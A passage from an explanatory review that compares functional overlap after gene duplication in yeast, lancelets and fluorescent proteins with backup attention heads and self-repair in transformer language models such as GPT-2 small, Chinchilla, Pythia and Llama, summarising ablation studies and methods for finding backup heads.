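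Suppose a mutation weakens repressor 2 from 200 to 20 at both operators. This would harm a cell with one repressor, but here fitness does not change, because the ratio F₂₂ / F₁₂ is still 1 and repressor 1 keeps both M terms at 200. Most of the successful paths included an early weakening of this kind. From the second mutation onward, the weakened repressor and one of the operators could adapt to each other, and each step increased fitness. When the simulation kept the 20 best networks in each round, 70 percent of the paths took only five to nine mutations.

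The team then required both repressors to bind tightly throughout. The simulation had to keep more than 1,000 networks per round before even half of the starting sequences could diverge, and 22 percent never did. Redundancy therefore mattered, but only for about one mutation. Divergence did not require long periods of neutral drift, because selection could begin to favor the new interaction before further harmful mutations silenced the spare copy.

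These paths depend on the assumption that separate control of two genes benefits the cell from the start. Poelwijk and colleagues acknowledge that this benefit is usually absent after a duplication, in which case one copy most likely falls silent. Even when a fully diverged network had a 5 percent advantage in a population of 100,000, only 17 percent of the simulated paths succeeded.

### Escape from adaptive conflict

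A different explanation is that the second function existed before the duplication. In this model, called escape from adaptive conflict, a single gene can't improve at one function without getting worse at the other. Duplication lets selection improve each copy separately. Tomanek (2024), in *Shining a light on Ohno’s dilemma*, points out that Ohno himself proposed duplication as a way to resolve such conflicts.

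The best-studied example is a pair of yeast genes for using the sugar galactose, *GAL1* and *GAL3*, which are paralogs from the yeast genome doubling. *GAL1* makes galactokinase, an enzyme that processes the sugar. *GAL3* makes a sensor that, when galactose is present, captures a repressor protein and so allows the galactose genes to turn on. Another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, whose lineage split off before the doubling, still has one gene that does both jobs.

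The gene's two roles require different levels of activity. A cell saves resources by making almost no enzyme without galactose and a lot with it, but the sensor must already be present for the cell to detect galactose when it arrives. *Polyploidy and the Evolution of Complex Traits* explains that shutting the single gene down tightly would leave too little of the protein to act as a sensor.

Chris Todd Hittinger and Sean Carroll tested this explanation in 2007. *A gene divided reveals details of natural selection* (Devitt, 2007) reports that they swapped regions of the yeast genome to see how these affected the two genes, and inserted the single gene from the other species. In their fitness tests in genetically modified *K. lactis*, summarized in *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes*, raising the output of the part that supplied the enzyme increased fitness, while raising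 the output of the part equivalent to *GAL3* reduced it. Baker's yeast has a separate gene for each, so it can raise one without the other, which a single gene that makes both can't do.

Josephides and Moses (2011), in *Modeling the evolution of a classic genetic switch*, estimated the effect on the whole system with a computer model. In the model, galactose raised the amount of enzyme about 105-fold in modern yeast, but only 6-fold when a single gene under the control of the *K. lactis* regulatory region replaced *GAL1* and *GAL3*. Without galactose, the one-gene cell made about 27,000 sensor molecules, compared with about 5,000 in the modern cell. They chose the model's settings to match modern yeast and assumed that the rest of the ancestral network was the same, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

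Both this account and neutral subfunctionalization explain the division of labor, but they predict different effects on fitness. If only neutral losses had occurred, the pair would be no better than the ancestral gene. The *K. lactis* tests and the stronger response of *GAL1* both point to an advantage from separating the two jobs. The proteins also seem to have specialized. Gal3 binds the repressor more than ten times as tightly as Gal1 does, and cells that make Gal1 in place of Gal3 take longer to start growing on galactose. *GAL1* and *GAL3* therefore don't fit strict subfunctionalization, which allows no such gains.

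This evidence doesn't rule out a role for neutral change. *K. lactis* is a living relative that has evolved for as long as baker's yeast, so it may differ from their common ancestor. *GAL3* lost its enzyme activity and two of the three sites through which the activator protein controls it, and some of these losses could have been neutral. The fitness tests show that separate control is beneficial, but they don't show what preserved both copies in the first generations after the genome doubled. Neutral losses might have preserved the pair before selection improved it, the order Rastogi and Liberles proposed.

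Specialization also remains incomplete. *GAL Regulon in the Yeast S. cerevisiae is Highly Evolvable* reports that yeast can't grow on galactose without *GAL1* but can grow after a delay without *GAL3*, because Gal1 still senses galactose weakly.

The fluorescent-protein experiment had a similar conflict because mutations that improved green light reduced blue. Mihajlovic and colleagues expected that, under selection for both colors, one copy would specialize in green and the other in blue. They found no such pairs among the cells with two working copies, and the main green-shifting mutations stayed below 1 percent in those populations. They don't know why. Duplication evidently does not always resolve a conflict within a gene, at least not in five rounds.

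### A new function made by loss

*Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* (Bridgham, Brown and colleagues, 2008) describes a case in which a harmful mutation produced a new function, though such mutations have so far appeared here as the main obstacle to new functions. Steroid receptors are proteins that bind to particular DNA sites and turn on nearby genes when a hormone such as estrogen attaches to them. An ancient duplication produced two lineages of these receptors in the ancestors of vertebrates and lancelets (also called amphioxus).

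Reconstructions of the ancestral receptor indicate that it responded to estrogens. In vertebrates, one lineage kept this response, while the other evolved receptors for testosterone, progesterone, cortisol and related hormones. In the lancelet *Branchiostoma floridae*, BfSR, the counterpart of the second lineage, kept the response to estrogens, while BfER, the counterpart of the vertebrate estrogen receptors, lost it.

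BfER still binds to the DNA sites that BfSR uses. In cultured cells, BfSR activated a test gene when the researchers added estrogen, but adding more BfER weakened the activation. BfER was occupying the sites without turning on the gene. A mutation that stopped BfER from binding DNA also stopped the repression.

To find out how easily such a repressor could arise, the team compared the parts of the receptors that hold the hormone. BfER differed from a human estrogen receptor at 11 of 18 positions, and BfSR at only three. The team introduced into BfSR two of BfER's changes that they expected to disrupt hormone binding. Either one alone turned BfSR from an activator into a repressor of its normal version. Each change requires mutating only one DNA letter.

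The classical model and the DDC model both assume that a defective copy has no effect on the other copy. This assumption fails when the copies compete for the same DNA sites or bind to each other, because a partly broken protein can interfere with a working one. If the interference is useful, selection preserves the damaged copy. Bridgham and colleagues think this happened in the lancelet, where the repressor may adjust estrogen responses in particular tissues.

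More often, the interference is probably harmful. Selection then removes interfering mutations from both copies, which slows the loss of the pair and gives it more time to acquire a new function. Neither effect applies to mutations that destroy the protein completely, because they leave no protein to interfere.

Bridgham and colleagues cite other families in which loss of function produced repressors. Some primate receptors bind a cell-death signal but can't pass it on, so they act as decoys that protect the cell. How much this process has influenced genomes in general is unknown. Bridgham and colleagues cite the strong purifying selection on recent duplicates in the single-celled organism *Paramecium* as consistent with their idea, but selection for balanced amounts of protein could produce the same pattern.

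The lancelet evidence is strongest on the biochemistry. The researchers introduced the mutations into modern BfSR, not the ancestral protein, and measured the effects in cultured cells. Both genes are active in the lancelet's ovary and in the early sperm-producing cells of the testis, so the two proteins probably occur together in the animal. No one has tested whether the animal benefits from the repression, and current data can't establish whether BfER lost its hormone response before or after the two genes became active in partly different tissues.

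## Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In the earlier cases, the overlap began with the copying of a gene. The best-studied overlap in transformers is between attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and its position in that layer, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured performance by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had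 the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

To find the heads responsible, the team ran the model on each sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. No name repeats in that version, so it has no correct answer. They kept the replacement from affecting later heads, which isolated the head's direct effect on the logits. Then they worked backward to the heads that influenced the ones they had found.

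The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". The three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. On average, 59 percent of their attention goes to the correct name. When given a single name, they ranked it among their five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

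Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same name as the name movers but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions and so reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

The model's mistakes fit this account. If it finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent.

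### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any similar heads. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated the search for direct effects without the name movers and found other heads that now pushed the output toward the correct name. They gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight that did not belong to another class and had an effect above 2 percent, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. They guessed that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but did not test this.

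The eight heads behaved quite differently from one another before the knockout.

| Backup heads | Where they attend in the intact model | What they copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mainly the correct name | The correct name |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Both names equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | Mainly the first mention of the repeated name | The repeated name |
| 9.7 | The second mention of the repeated name | Apparently the repeated name |

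Only half of the backups resemble name movers, and the last two normally favor the wrong name, so the overlap is degeneracy. Each backup also contributes little by itself. In tests of whether every head in the circuit was necessary, heads 9.0 and 11.9 each changed the logit difference by only about 0.04.

The backups are not the only reason that the logit difference held up. After the knockout, the negative heads lowered the correct name's logit less than before, and head 10.7 even began to raise it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) estimates how much each later component contributed to the repair:

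share of component *c* = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

Here x_c is the component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, y_c is its contribution afterward, and the sum covers all components after the name movers. The two negative heads together account for 39 percent. They suppress the name that the model is about to predict, so they suppress less when the name movers no longer promote "Mary".

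The negative heads also change how much the name movers appear to matter. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports that mean-ablating the two negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27, while ablating them together with the name movers raised it by only 0.14 relative to the intact model. With the negative heads gone, removing the name movers therefore lowered the logit difference by about 2.13. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, which left the negative heads in place, removing the name movers lowered it by less than 0.2. A large part of the apparent backup thus comes from the two negative heads, which normally oppose the name movers.

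### Why the loss was 5 percent in one study and 11 percent in another

When Gong and colleagues removed the same three name movers, the logit difference fell 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29. That is about twice the percentage drop Wang and colleagues found. The two teams used different values to replace the heads' outputs.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that followed the same template but contained three unrelated names. The average no longer identifies the correct name, but it keeps whatever is common to these sentences, such as the fact that the head is writing a name. Later components may depend on this constant part. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which removes it too. Wang and colleagues had also tried zero ablation but found the results noisy.

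The prompts also differed, because Gong and colleagues used a single template, on which the intact model's margin was smaller. A loss of 0.28 would be only 8 percent of Wang and colleagues' margin of 3.56. When Gong and colleagues zeroed the same heads in another experiment, the margin fell from 2.58 to 2.36, or about 9 percent. The stronger ablation probably explains part of the gap, but neither study separates the ablation's effect from that of the prompts.

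Mean ablation also removes different amounts of information from different sentences. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compared each head's average output with its outputs on a sentence and on the same sentence with the names swapped. The average should fall between those two outputs, but it fell outside that range in 40 percent of the sentence pairs for head 9.6 and 8 percent for head 9.9.

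The choice of replacement sentences affects which heads seem to belong to the circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds that head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, ranks second in importance when the replacements come from sentences with three unrelated names. If the replacement sentences instead swap tokens symmetrically, a standard measure ranks this head and the other three in its class outside the top 26.

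### Removing the backups as well

Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers and the eight backups together. The table compares the loss of margin from removing each group at once with the sum of the losses from removing its heads one at a time.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single losses | Loss when removed together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
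| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the losses from removing each head alone. For random sets of the same size, the damage was roughly equal to that sum. Removing both groups caused a loss of 1.30, compared with 0.28 and 0.30 for removing each group alone, so the joint-loss interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Because the two separate losses are about equal, their size doesn't show which group normally performs the task.

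In the intact model, the name movers directly added 2.52 to the margin and the backups added 0.57, while the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. After the name movers were removed, the backups directly added 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so the eight documented backups do only part of the repair, as *Copy Suppression* also reports.

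Even with all eleven heads removed, the model kept about half of its margin and still chose the correct name in 71 percent of cases. Other components can therefore do part of the task.

In the intact model, backup head 10.6 already directed 29 percent of its attention from the end of the sentence to the correct name, but it directly added only 0.07 to the margin. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, its contribution rose to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero.

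Ahmad and colleagues did not find this increase. They gradually changed the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 toward their values when the two names are swapped, and measured how the contributions of ten later heads changed. Seven responded in proportion to the change, which the team takes as evidence that these heads already opposed the name movers in the intact model. Head 10.6 showed no measurable response.

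Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, 10.0, in place. They also measured a head's total effect, including its influence on later components, whereas Gong and colleagues measured only its direct contribution. When the reference values were chosen differently, all ten of Ahmad and colleagues' heads responded, including 10.6. The increase from 0.07 to 0.21 is therefore reasonable evidence about the head's direct output when all three name movers are missing, but weaker evidence about its importance to the whole computation.

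### A score for finding backups

Conditional co-ablation is Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups without knowing in advance which heads they are. The researcher supplies a set of primary heads, *S*. For each remaining head *u*, the method measures how much removing *u* changes the model's output, first with *S* in place and then with *S* removed. The score is the difference between the two:

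score(*u*) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z − z_u)

Here z stands for the intact model's logits, and the subscripts list the heads removed. The function E turns a change *v* in the logits into a single number:

E(*v*) = average over prompts of Σ p_i · (v_i − v̄)²

In this formula, p_i is the intact model's probability for token *i*, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore a weighted variance of the logit changes, with more weight on tokens that were more likely under the intact model. It is zero if every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

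Suppose that removing a head has an effect of 0.02 in the intact model and 0.10 after *S* is removed. Its score is 0.08. A head whose removal has an effect of 0.50 in both cases scores zero, because it was just as important before. Since the method uses the whole output, it also doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

When *S* contains only one head, the difference between the two changes in the logits, before E is applied, is the joint-loss interaction of that head and *u*. Gong and colleagues prove that for larger sets this difference equals the sum of all interactions between *u* and any combination of heads in *S*. The method thus includes interactions among three or more heads without testing every combination. GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, excluding the name movers, and scoring them all takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the run of the intact model.

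### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues' proof that a fully dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model rests on a simple example:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

The pattern *w* raises the logit of the correct answer. The variable *q* is 1 while the primary heads work and 0 after their removal. The backup's activity, *b*, is normally 1 and becomes 0 if a researcher removes the backup. A third component, *n*, also has an activity of 1, but it does not appear in the formula and never affects the output.

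When *q* is 1, the bracketed expression equals 1 whatever the value of *b*. Removing either *b* or *n* leaves the output unchanged. Small changes to either one also have no effect, so a gradient-based method gives both a score of zero. Any score that uses only a component's activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it must therefore treat *b* and *n* alike.

If the researcher removes the primary heads, *q* becomes 0 and the expression in brackets equals *b*. The backup now supplies all of *w*, so removing the backup too destroys the answer, while removing *n* still has no effect.

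The proof shows that such a case is possible, not that trained models contain perfectly dormant backups. The documented backups in GPT-2 small are not fully dormant, since together they add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. The proof also covers only measurements of one component at a time, so comparing components may still reveal a backup without removing anything. Gong and colleagues found the documented backups almost as well with a co-activation score as with conditional co-ablation. The score ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers.

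### How well the score recovers the known backups

The team tested several rankings by ROC-AUC, the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. They also removed the name movers and fixed each method's eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so those heads could not respond to the removal. If the heads were compensating, this should lower the margin further.

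| Method | ROC-AUC | Documented backups in its top eight | Further loss of margin when its top eight are frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 0.93 | 3 | 1.97 |
| Effect of removal, measured only after the name movers are gone | 0.758 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Random heads | 0.5 (chance) | 0.25 | 0.27 |

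Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by 0.57, so they were compensating, and their response accounts for a substantial part of the model's remaining margin. The freezing test is less useful for choosing between methods, because a head can matter after the name movers are removed without being one of the backups. The best gradient-based score identified none of the documented backups, yet freezing the heads it selected lowered the margin more than freezing those selected by conditional co-ablation.

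The high ROC-AUC also hides some errors at the top of the ranking. Only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups, so a method can rank most heads correctly even if half of its top eight are not documented backups. Some of those heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' cutoff excluded.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers together with each method's top eight heads, and compared the resulting margins with those from removing the name movers and the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 on average for conditional co-ablation and by 1.24 for random heads. This advantage over random heads is modest, and 0.99 is large relative to the intact margin of 2.57, although Gong and colleagues call the match close. The answer probabilities matched more closely.

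Another problem is that Wang and colleagues found the backups used as test labels by removing the name movers, which conditional co-ablation also does. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second set of likely backups using only the intact model, choosing heads that attended to the correct name, could copy it and contributed little to the output. Three of the five heads they found were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation recovered the set with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, against 0.444 for single removals in the intact model, so its success doesn't depend entirely on how Wang and colleagues chose the labels.

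### Removing the wrong heads

The late-layer backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. To test this, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in loss of margin, size of the change in the output and average layer. They then used each set in place of the name movers. The average ROC-AUC on new prompts was 0.40, slightly worse than chance, compared with about 0.94 for the real name movers.

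The method still worked when the researchers supplied only one of the three name movers, with a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Adding unrelated heads lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. A researcher who uses the method on a new circuit therefore doesn't need the complete list of primary heads, but including unrelated heads can make the results worse.

All eight backup heads are in the last three layers, so a method that simply favored late heads would also score well. When the team ranked only the heads in those layers, conditional co-ablation still scored 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single removals.

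### Eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups for this task, so Gong and colleagues tested a simpler behavior in eight models from six families, ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a random token sequence twice and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Induction heads make this possible by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it.

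In all eight models, removing the four strongest induction heads and the ten other heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest harmed prediction more than removing the same four heads and ten random ones. The harm was 1.9 times as large in Pythia-160M, the smallest ratio, and 22 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B.

Simpler ways of choosing heads did nearly as well. Ablating each model's next ten strongest induction heads caused more harm than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. A gradient-based score from the intact model did slightly better on average across the model families, with a ratio of 6.86 against 6.70. The comparison also counts all harm from ablating the extra heads, including harm this would have caused in the intact model. The result shows the method finds heads that matter for this behavior, but it is weak evidence that those heads are dormant backups.

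In a more direct test, the team removed four kinds of primary heads in GPT-2 small and checked whether the conditional score predicted how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. The score works much better for the name movers' documented backups than for compensation in general.

### The four tests of subfunctionalization

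In the trained network, the name movers and their backups clearly overlap in function. At the end of the sentence, the backups attend to the correct name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do on average, and their contribution triples when the name movers are missing. But the overlap is partial, and researchers have mostly measured it on one kind of sentence. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that parts are more likely to look redundant when researchers study a narrow task. Heads that substitute for each other in choosing a name may do different things in other text.

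The need test gives a mixed result. Removing both groups causes more than twice the combined loss from removing each one separately, so the model needs them jointly. But removing either group alone does little harm, whereas strict subfunctionalization requires that the system need each part separately. In this respect, the heads are more like the yeast gene pairs that still back each other up than like the ring proteins Vma3 and Vma11, neither of which can replace the other.

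There is no evidence that the name movers and the backups had a common origin or underwent reciprocal loss. The experiments used only the finished model, so they can't show whether the two groups once shared more of the task, or whether either gained a function during training. Checkpoints from training could show when each head began to copy names.

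## Self-repair in larger language models

The work on GPT-2 small left open whether self-repair was limited to that model and one kind of sentence. Wang and colleagues had also guessed that dropout caused the model to learn to compensate, but nobody had tested this. Later studies found self-repair widely in larger models and on ordinary text, but they differ on what happens when a researcher removes a component.

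### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and tracked the logit of the model's most likely answer.

For every layer, they compared two measures of importance, the layer's direct effect on that logit and the drop in the logit when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also harm later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller.

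To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while other attention layers hardly changed. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

The late MLP layers also responded to upstream ablations. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the most likely answer, an effect the team calls erasure. After an ablation, they lowered it less.

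The total compensation is the sum of the changes in the later layers' direct effects. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 points to the answer's logit. If, after its ablation, a later attention layer adds 0.6 more than before and the late MLP layers subtract 0.8 less, the compensation is 1.4 and the logit falls by only 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they match the proportion McGrath and colleagues found in the middle of the network, where later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

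When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less than usual. Later attention layers contributed much more when an earlier layer was ablated. Across prompts, the direct effect of layer 23 explained 92 percent of the variance in the size of the compensation.

The result established that self-repair does not require dropout. But removing an entire attention layer is a drastic change because it removes many heads at once. All the prompts also asked for facts that the model knew.

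### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time and measured the effect on the kind of text the models had learned from. Their main example was Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens from its own training data. For each token, they compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

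self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually has almost no direct effect on the correct token, so ΔDE is close to the negative of the head's original direct effect. The table shows the possible outcomes for a head with a direct effect of 0.5. The second row is their example.

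| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing made up for the loss |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the prediction improved |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components also got worse |

For many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, repair was partial on average. Removing such a head still did some harm, but less than its direct effect would suggest. The same held for models of other sizes and families.

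The amount of self-repair varies widely around the averages. In Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted the results for four heads on 5,000 individual tokens. Even for heads with clear repair on average, the amount ranged from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how far the logit would fall. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

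### Rescaling and erasing neurons

Evidence for the first mechanism came from heads in the last layer. Pythia models run the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, so no component can respond to the loss of a last-layer head. Yet some of these heads also showed self-repair.

The cause is normalization. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a scale that reflects the stream's overall size. A head that promotes the correct token usually writes in roughly the same direction as many other components, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, the change in the logit is:

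Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

S is the scale before the ablation and S′ is the scale after it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head has a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the scale so that S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, although no other component has changed its output.

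How often this happens depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The scale shrank on 91 percent of these tokens with resampling ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

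Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Elsewhere they give 30 percent as an upper figure for its share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The estimate depends on how they handled the raw ratios, which were often extreme, so they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent. They treat the estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

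The second mechanism is a neuron-level version of the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in whole MLP layers. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Some neurons lower the logit of a token that earlier components have promoted. Suppose a head adds 1 point to a token's logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

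A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head and ranked the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer by how much each compensated for the loss. The top neuron restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. But the important neurons vary by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens studied.

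They gave no overall share for these neurons. They suspect that about 40 percent of the neurons in the final layer change a little after an ablation, and that these changes largely cancel out. Ranking neurons by repair therefore puts some large positive changes at the top even when other neurons offset them.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood example of erasure is attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads in the indirect-object circuit. *Copy Suppression* describes what it does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because words that have already appeared are likely to recur. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes "war" more likely.

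The head's weights show both steps. For 96 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, predicting the token makes the head attend to it more strongly than to any other token. For 85 percent, attending to the token makes it one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. These calculations simplify by treating each position as if it held information about only one token.

To test the description on real text, the team stripped the head of everything except copy suppression. The stripped head could attend only to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and it could only lower the logits of the tokens it attended to. The team then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

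effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped head / divergence with the head fully ablated)

The result was 76.9 percent, which means that if ablating the head's direct effect changes the output by 1 unit on average, the stripped head changes it by only 0.23 units.

Head 10.7 thus has a function on ordinary text that doesn't involve repair, and its contribution to self-repair is a side effect of that function.

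The backup heads in the same circuit, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers promote it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more, which raises its logit.

The signals also differ. The team removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit, so that later heads could not read it. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must be responding to other information in the name movers' output, which the team did not identify.

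It is less clear how common copy suppression is in other models. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, the two heads that show it most clearly are among the three that most strongly oppose the correct name in the indirect-object task. The Pythia models also have copy-suppressing heads, but the effect is weaker.

### A dose instead of a deletion

Erasing neurons and copy-suppressing heads both oppose a signal in the intact model, and their opposition weakens when the signal is removed. In their October 2026 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way, and that no later unit switches on after an ablation. They say earlier studies couldn't establish this because a deletion tests only one altered value of the signal, which isn't enough to distinguish a component that switches on at some threshold from one that responds in proportion to the signal.

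They therefore varied the strength of the signal. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two neurons, which the team calls the core, supplied 53 to 57 percent of the margin.

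The dose λ measures how much of the core's normal signal remains when a researcher forces a core neuron to some value *v*:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Here *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner, and Δ is the activation on the partner minus the activation on the statement. If the activation is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then *m* is 5 and Δ is −6. Leaving the neuron at 8 gives a dose of +1, the normal signal. Setting it to 5 gives a dose of 0, so the neuron carries no information about which statement the model has read. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1, the full signal for the opposite answer.

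The standard forms of ablation also correspond to doses, but ones that researchers don't control. In this example, zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 5 / (−6), or about −1.7, which more than reverses the signal. If the neuron averages 6 across many statements, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.33. For a pair with activations of 5.5 and 4.5, the same average gives a dose of +2, so mean ablation would double the signal it was meant to remove.

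At each dose, the team measured how much a later unit contributed to the margin. They compared the margin with the unit left alone and the margin after replacing its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement at the corresponding dose. A positive contribution *E* supports the correct answer and a negative one opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the contribution lay close to a straight line:

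E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is its response to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, while one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

For example, one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B raises the logits of "false" and similar tokens. Its fitted values are own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398:

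- **Normal signal:** E(+1) = −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.791
- **No signal:** E(0) = −0.393
- **Reversed signal:** E(−1) = −0.393 + 0.398 = +0.005

In the intact model (a dose of +1), this neuron lowers the margin by 0.76, averaged over true and false statements. It lowers the margin by about half as much when the core's signal is removed, and has almost no effect (+0.04) when the signal is reversed (a dose of −1). The linear relationship between dose and contribution fails at extreme doses. At −7, it predicts a contribution of about +2.4, but the measured value was about +1.6, so the team claims the relationship only between −1 and +1.

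### How much the law explains

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that lie after the core, mostly neurons and parts of attention heads. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly failed the statistical test.

A unit can have a reliable slope even if a straight line describes it poorly, and in some of the 68 the line explains less than 10 percent of the variation. Better evidence for the shape comes from doses the team held back. They fitted the lines at +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the responses at +½ and −½, with a typical error of 9 percent of a unit's total range of response. This counts against a sharp switch inside the range of doses, but the team notes that other smooth curves might fit as well.

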